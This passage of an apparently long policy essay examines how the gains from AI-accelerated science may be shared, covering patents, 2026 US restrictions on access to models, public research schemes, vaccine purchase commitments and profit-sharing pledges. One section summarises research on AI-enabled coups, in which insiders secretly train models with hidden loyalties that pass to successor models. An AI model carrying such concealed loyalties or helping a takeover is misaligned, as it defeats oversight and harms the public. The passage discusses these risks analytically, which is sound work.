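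Scientists who use a company's model may also have to reveal their unpublished ideas to the company. The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzymes shows why a laboratory might hesitate to do so if the company also does biology, although nobody in the dispute alleged deliberate copying.

### Patents on AI-made inventions

Patent law in the United States and Europe requires an inventor to be a person. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by filing applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal rejected them in 2021, and a US appeals court reached the same conclusion in 2022.

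People can still patent what they invent with AI. November 2025 guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person counts as the inventor if they *conceived* the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The European Patent Office requires applicants to name a person as the inventor but doesn't check whether that person made the invention. In a 2021 decision, its appeal board said it knew of no case law preventing a machine's user or owner from naming themselves as the inventor.

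A chemist who works out the final molecule with help from a supervised agent can easily meet the American rule that a person must conceive the invention. The rule gets harder to meet as automation increases. If an AI system chose the target, designed the molecule and planned the tests, perhaps nobody conceived the invention, and a court could later cancel the patent. Competitors would then be free to copy the invention, but companies might respond by keeping more discoveries secret. Secrecy protects a manufacturing process much better than a pill, which a rival can analyse. Even without a patent, though, regulators keep generic copies of new drugs off the market for several years.

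MacAskill and Moorhouse worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a company with a lead in AI could file patents on an unprecedented scale. Patents normally last 20 years from filing. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as much progress would happen during a patent's term as now happens in 200 years. But the patent might also lose its value much sooner, because competitors would find better alternatives. The greatest danger therefore comes from broad patents on things later inventors can't avoid using, such as a basic method of editing genes.

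### The bargaining power of researchers and workers

Researchers have influence partly because their employers need them. They can refuse a project. They can also leave for a competitor, as Jan Leike did, and take what they know with them. AI systems don't resign, so a company that automated its research would lose fewer ideas to competitors. In Nordhaus's terms, its share of the gains would shrink more slowly.

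If AI did researchers' work, the money that now pays them could go to the AI's owners as profit or to customers as lower prices, depending on competition. Technicians and nurses who do the remaining tasks could earn more until robots took over those tasks too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something similar across the economy. If people's labour is no longer needed, most income will go to owners of capital and land, and ownership is much more unequal than income. For example, if output triples while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20%, workers' total income stays the same while owners' income grows sixfold. Workers might still benefit from new medicines and other things that money can't buy today, but they would have less leverage to demand a larger share.

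### Who got access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers could exploit them. On 2 June a US executive order asked companies to submit new models for testing 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out using it to create a mandatory licensing system, as Adam Conner points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress).

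Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a similar model with stronger safeguards. The company decided it could comply only by cutting off every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. Lawfare describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

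On 26 June the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The department soon lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

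In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of CNBC's report). The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the rules cover (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules over open-source developers, most of whom have not.

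The officials involved were worried about hacking, and there are reasonable arguments for letting a government block a dangerous model. Anthropic itself supports such a power if the law sets out a clear and transparent process. But a general-purpose model that can find software flaws may also help biologists, and a foreign laboratory that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight. A 19-day interruption is a nuisance today, but if research ran ten times as fast, a laboratory could lose as much progress in that time as it now makes in half a year.

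Restrictions imposed just before a model's release may widen the gap between the models a company can use and those its customers can use, because, as Chatham House points out, these restrictions don't slow the development of new models.

### From a research lead to political power

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a lead in research could become a lasting political advantage. Countries or companies with better technology could buy up scarce minerals, build solar farms on the high seas, or shape regulations before others understood what was at stake.

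Accelerating growth would make a lead more valuable. Under steady exponential growth, an economy one year ahead of another stays ahead by the same percentage. If output were instead proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current year and T is the date at which output would become infinite, the same one-year lead would produce a widening gap. The leader would be 11% larger when the follower was ten years from T, and twice as large when the follower was two years from T. Real growth would slow before output became infinite, but the gap would widen for as long as growth followed this path.

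Automated armies and bureaucracies would be even more dangerous. Today even dictators need the support of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with AI systems that always obeyed could govern without that support.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of the law. A few people at an AI company could secretly train models to serve them, and if those models then did AI R&D, they could pass the hidden loyalty on to their successors. A small group might also have sole access to systems that excel at planning, hacking or designing weapons. This last danger is worse when the models are unreleased, because outsiders can't prepare for abilities they don't know about.

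No experiment can show how likely such a takeover is. A takeover would require armed forces to hand over a great deal of control, and slow steps such as building factories would give opponents time to react. The events of 2026 suggest that governments have more power than AI companies for now, since a single letter took Anthropic's best models off the market. That is not very reassuring if the government is the threat. Conner imagines an administration that lets its own party use the newest models before an election while secretly denying them to the opposition.

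### Why the gains may spread anyway

The best argument against lasting concentration of the gains is that AI companies have struggled to stay far ahead of one another. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in quick succession, so neither could have kept the result to itself for long. Outsiders also soon understood the main idea. If two companies make the same discovery at about the same time, each has less power to charge for it.

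Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices further. The best of them come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. They could lower the price of AI as Cipla's generics lowered the price of HIV drugs, and a government can't easily withdraw a model that people have already copied. American restrictions may also increase demand for them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on US models could help Chinese companies sell their own, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the crackdown as a warning to foreign customers against relying on American AI.

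This argument is strong for today's products. Most users don't need the best model, and a six-month-old one may be good enough to help with a literature search or a statistical analysis. The argument is weaker for research in which being first matters. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a company could patent a great deal in that time.

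People also need chips to run a free model and a laboratory to test its ideas. Similarly, generic HIV drugs reached millions only after governments and international funds paid for them and clinics found enough staff. The supply of free models isn't guaranteed either. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, reports that China is also tightening control over its most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs, people could keep using the versions they already had, but those would fall further behind the newest models each month.

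## What arrangements would spread the gains?

Most new public schemes give computing power and AI models to scientists in rich countries. The best evidence that arrangements can spread benefits further comes from medicine, where purchase commitments and generic licences have helped new products reach poor countries sooner. AI companies' promises to share their profits could involve far more money, but few are binding.

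### Access for scientists

The largest public scheme is the US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Research teams propose projects that address listed national challenges, such as cheaper nuclear power, and the winners can use AI agents, companies' models and the Department of Energy's supercomputers. Grants are $500,000 to $750,000 for small projects and $6 million to $15 million over three years for large ones (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

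The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) listed contributions from more than 15 federal agencies. The Department of Energy (2026) reported another $800 million from partners, though that includes computing credits and access to models as well as cash. Much of the early federal money wasn't new. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the American think tank IFP, traces most of the first $614 million to the department's regular budget.

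The Department of Energy had selected only 297 Genesis Mission projects by October, at most 6% of the more than 5,000 proposals reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). However, companies make up almost half of the 342 participating institutions, and IFP warns against simply handing public money, data and expertise to industry.

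IFP also thinks the programme has too many goals. The order that created it invoked the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, while Genesis had 26 challenges and now has 33. Some of these challenges involve designing nuclear weapons, so not all of the $5 billion is meant to produce benefits that people can share.

A more serious worry is that Genesis will grow while other research shrinks. The president's 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, though Congress has the final say. The cut would remove nearly as much in one year as the whole Genesis commitment adds. Darío Gil, who heads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

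The National AI Research Resource, a separate American scheme, is not tied to the Genesis challenges. It has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, according to the NSF, which is now making it permanent. Its new operations centre will get $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026).

The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million hours on the AI chips of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, but no money. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so the total would cover 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Only UK-based organisations could apply, and academic project leads needed a post at lecturer level or above. Smaller projects can get up to 10,000 hours through a different route, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. A group can use these hours to train its own model or run an open-weight one,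 but it still has to pay for access to a company's closed model.

The European Union launched its scheme, RAISE, in November 2025 with €107 million in planned grants. The EU is also moving €600 million from its research budget to "gigafactories", huge clusters of AI chips on which scientists will get reserved time. Companies still have to build these, and Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU began offering them €10 billion for this only in July 2026. Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) quotes the investor Nathan Benaich calling EU spending on AI "perpetually 10-100 times too small". The article also reports that much of the grant money may not reach projects until 2028 or 2029, by which time the best tools may have changed several times. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others have since pledged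 resources to RAISE, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

All of these schemes mainly serve researchers in the places that fund them, so they do little for a laboratory in Malawi. Open-weight models could reach researchers elsewhere. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited contributors to help build a set of open-weight models for science.

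### Capacity to test results

Giving scientists more AI may just add to their backlog of untested hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) therefore urges governments to spend more on laboratories as well as on access to agents. Google sells such agents and would gain from both kinds of spending, but scientists do have this backlog.

The NSF has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. Scientists could send instructions over the internet and get data back without owning a robot. Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory, which the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) calls Europe's most advanced autonomous laboratory, cost £81 million. The American network therefore has roughly the budget of one such facility, which is little to share among all the country's scientists.

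The Department of Energy has a good model for sharing expensive equipment. Scientists apply for time on its X-ray sources and other machines, and those who intend to publish their results usually pay nothing. Companies that want to keep their results secret pay the full cost. The public gets knowledge in return for its subsidy, and small universities can use machines they could not afford to buy.

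However, automated laboratories suit only some fields. In much of biology, money for technicians and bench space may be more useful than robots. Google DeepMind, for example, pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist. IFP also notes that start-ups have raised large sums to build automated laboratories, and says governments should therefore concentrate on experiments that those companies neglect.

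Open datasets can save other laboratories from repeating experiments and provide training data for new tools, as the archive of protein structures did for AlphaFold. Britain has given start-up money to OpenBind, a consortium that measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. One Genesis Mission project aims to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). *A New National Purpose* (Boakye, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Britain require digital records of all new publicly funded research data, because most of the valuable information from experiments never gets published.

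The main objection is that a company can train a model on free public data and then charge the public to use it. Funders could require companies to share any model that public laboratories helped them train. But if the sharing conditions were too strict, companies would not take part and would keep their own data private.

Peer review is also short of capacity. In the British supercomputer call, every applicant had to review up to five other proposals, so each new application added a reviewer. This helps when AI makes applications easy to write. Officials assigned the proposals from a separate pool so that applicants couldn't improve their own chances by reviewing harshly. They then sorted proposals into tiers and chose partly at random among the strong ones. A lottery is fairer than ranking excellent proposals that reviewers can't reliably tell apart, but reviewers still have to remove the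 weak ones, and applicants may know little about one another's fields.

Google DeepMind suggests letting reviewers use AI agents to look for errors in papers, and asking authors for a short record of the prompts behind their main insights. Error-checking is a sensible place to start because AI reviewers tend to overrate AI-written papers.

### Problems with little profit in them

A company with an excellent research system will probably aim it at diseases that affect people who can pay for treatment. Governments and charities can change that by promising a reward. A prize pays for an invention. Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a quick test to help doctors choose the right antibiotic, and a Swedish team won it in 2024, ten years after the launch. An advance market commitment instead pays for each dose or device that reaches users, so a company earns nothing from an invention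 that stays in the laboratory.

The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills hundreds of thousands of young children a year. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers had to promise a yearly supply for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each got a share of the fund:

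subsidy = $1.5 billion × (doses promised per year / 200 million)

A company that promised 30 million doses a year could thus earn $225 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its first 64 million doses, about a fifth of its ten-year total. After that it got only the basic price, which the vaccine alliance Gavi and the recipient countries paid.

GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India in 2020. By 2016, poor countries were receiving enough vaccine for about 50 million children a year. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. They also found that the vaccine spread through these countries about five years faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

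Adding the $1.5 billion to the basic price of three doses for 150 million children gives about $3.1 billion, or $4,400 per life saved, before the cost of giving the injections. That is excellent value if those children would otherwise have gone without the vaccine, but some would have got it anyway, so the cost per extra life saved is higher.

MSF argued that donors had overpaid two rich companies for a product that already existed. An earlier version had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and both companies' new vaccines were nearly ready. MSF wanted to pay $5 per child for all three doses, less than half the $10.50 they cost at the basic price. The Serum Institute later charged $2 a dose, which suggests MSF was right about how cheap the vaccine could become. But the cheaper vaccine arrived ten years after the first two, and many children would have died if donors had waited for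 it.

The programme is therefore good evidence that a commitment can get factories built and doses delivered, but much weaker evidence that it can get a new vaccine invented. When a vaccine doesn't exist yet, donors have to specify in advance what they will buy. If they set the standard too low, they pay for a mediocre product, and if they set it too high, nobody tries to meet it. AI could make such commitments cheaper by reducing the cost of discovery, but the reward must still cover trials and factories.

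### Trials, approval and licences

Britain's RECOVERY trial showed how fast a rigorous trial can be. It began in March 2020 and tested existing drugs on hospital patients with Covid-19. Doctors enrolled patients during ordinary care, a computer assigned treatments at random, and researchers took most of the results from routine health records. Within about 100 days, a comparison of some 6,400 patients showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among those on ventilators by about a third.

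The trial saved time on paperwork and recruitment without giving up randomisation or a large sample. Covid-19 made this unusually easy, because hospitals were full of patients and 28 days was long enough to count deaths. A trial in lung scarring would still need a year of treatment. But if routine enrolment tripled the pace of recruitment planned for rentosertib, it would save about 17 months, almost as much time as instant discovery would have.

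Approving drugs on early signs of benefit is riskier. In 2024, Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim examined 46 American accelerated approvals for cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up, and found that later trials had confirmed a benefit to patients in only 20. Since the end of 2022, the US regulator has been able to require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval. This keeps most of the gain in speed and makes it harder for a company to delay finding out that its drug doesn't work.

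Approval does little for poor patients if the price is too high. Lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection with two injections a year, has an American list price of about $28,000 a year. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved it for prevention, its maker Gilead gave six generic manufacturers free licences to supply 120 mostly poorer countries. Two of the manufacturers plan to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027. If they do, the gap in access between rich and poor countries will be about two years, compared with seven years for the first effective HIV treatment.

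The licences leave out Brazil and Argentina, although people there took part in the trials. Companies often exclude middle-income countries because they hope to charge more in them. Governments have the most power to change this before a drug exists, when a company wants public money, data or computing time. They could award a Genesis grant or time on Isambard-AI on the condition that generic manufacturers in poorer countries may make any resulting drug.

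### Shares in AI companies' profits

If AI companies became enormously profitable, they could pay for much of this. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. In their illustration, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's output. It owes 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

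With world output at $100 trillion, a company that made $200 billion would owe $1 billion, and one that made $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely, which is the best reason to ask for it early. But a company that agreed because it didn't expect to pay much may try to escape the promise once the profits arrive. A contract with an independent charity would make that harder, because the charity could sue. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a contract.

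OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. Its stake is valuable even if profits never become extraordinary, but it gave up its claim to everything above the cap, which is what a windfall clause is meant to secure.

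| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Only if a company signs an enforceable contract | The parties to the contract |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Yes, as property; new share issues can shrink it | The foundation's directors, under the eye of two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Apparently only on their word | Each founder |
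| Taxes | Yes | Legislatures |
| Publicly owned shares | Yes, as property | The government that owns them |

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. The pledges could amount to a very large sum, but they don't cover other shareholders' gains, and the founders choose who receives the money.

Taxes apply to every company, including those that have not promised to share their gains. Their main weakness is that companies can move profits to countries with low rates. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. In January 2026, however, they exempted American multinationals from some of the agreement's main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

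A government can also own shares. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, and the government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund's value a year. A similar fund could give citizens an income from AI even if their wages fell. But a government with a large stake in one AI company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed one of that company's models, so a small stake in many companies is safer.

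Taxes and public funds normally benefit the citizens of the country that collects the money. Charitable foundations can spend anywhere, so they can help people in countries without AI companies, but the public doesn't elect their directors.

### Openness and safety

Wide access to research tools lets more people benefit from them but also gives more people the means to do harm. Developers can limit who uses a tool, publish its findings without the methods, or release everything.

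| Approach | Who benefits? | Can the developer reverse it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Approved users | Yes | Poor or little-known laboratories may not get in |
| Results without methods | Anyone who can use the result | Partly, by publishing the methods later | Other scientists can't properly check the work |
| Open release | Anyone with suitable computers | No | Attackers get it too, and can remove safeguards |

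Tiered access can be generous. OpenSAFELY, a British system for health records, runs researchers' programs on patients' data and returns only summary results that staff have checked. Google DeepMind suggests building a similar system for AI agents that work with sensitive data on genes and viruses. Anthropic's early restrictions on Mythos were much stricter.

Withholding methods is difficult. In 2011 two research groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. Vaccine researchers and health agencies needed those details to recognise dangerous strains, but there was no system for sharing them with only those who needed them. The board reversed its advice within months, and both papers appeared in full. Withholding methods works better when the result is useful on its own. Doctors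 can give patients a new drug without knowing which prompts led to it, though other scientists would learn less from the discovery.

Open release works well for tools that offer attackers little. Evo 2, an open model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, is a harder case. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants so that it would be poor at designing them. Other researchers then trained it further on about a hundred human viruses and restored some of the missing ability. Leaving out data makes misuse harder for beginners, but it doesn't stop a skilled group that can get the omitted data.

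Developers therefore have good reason to start with tiered access when a tool could help cause mass deaths, since they can widen access later but can't recall an open model. They can open most other scientific tools much sooner. Safeguards outside the model would make wider access less risky. For example, if companies that make DNA to order checked every sequence and customer, someone with a dangerous design would find it harder to turn it into a virus.

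Tiered access could still exclude the laboratories that would gain most. Companies tend to approve partners they already know, and a government may approve only its own citizens. Public schemes like Isambard-AI already check applicants' identities and projects. They could also check foreign laboratories and reserve some places for them, so that a malaria researcher in Malawi would not need a contact at an AI company to use its best model.
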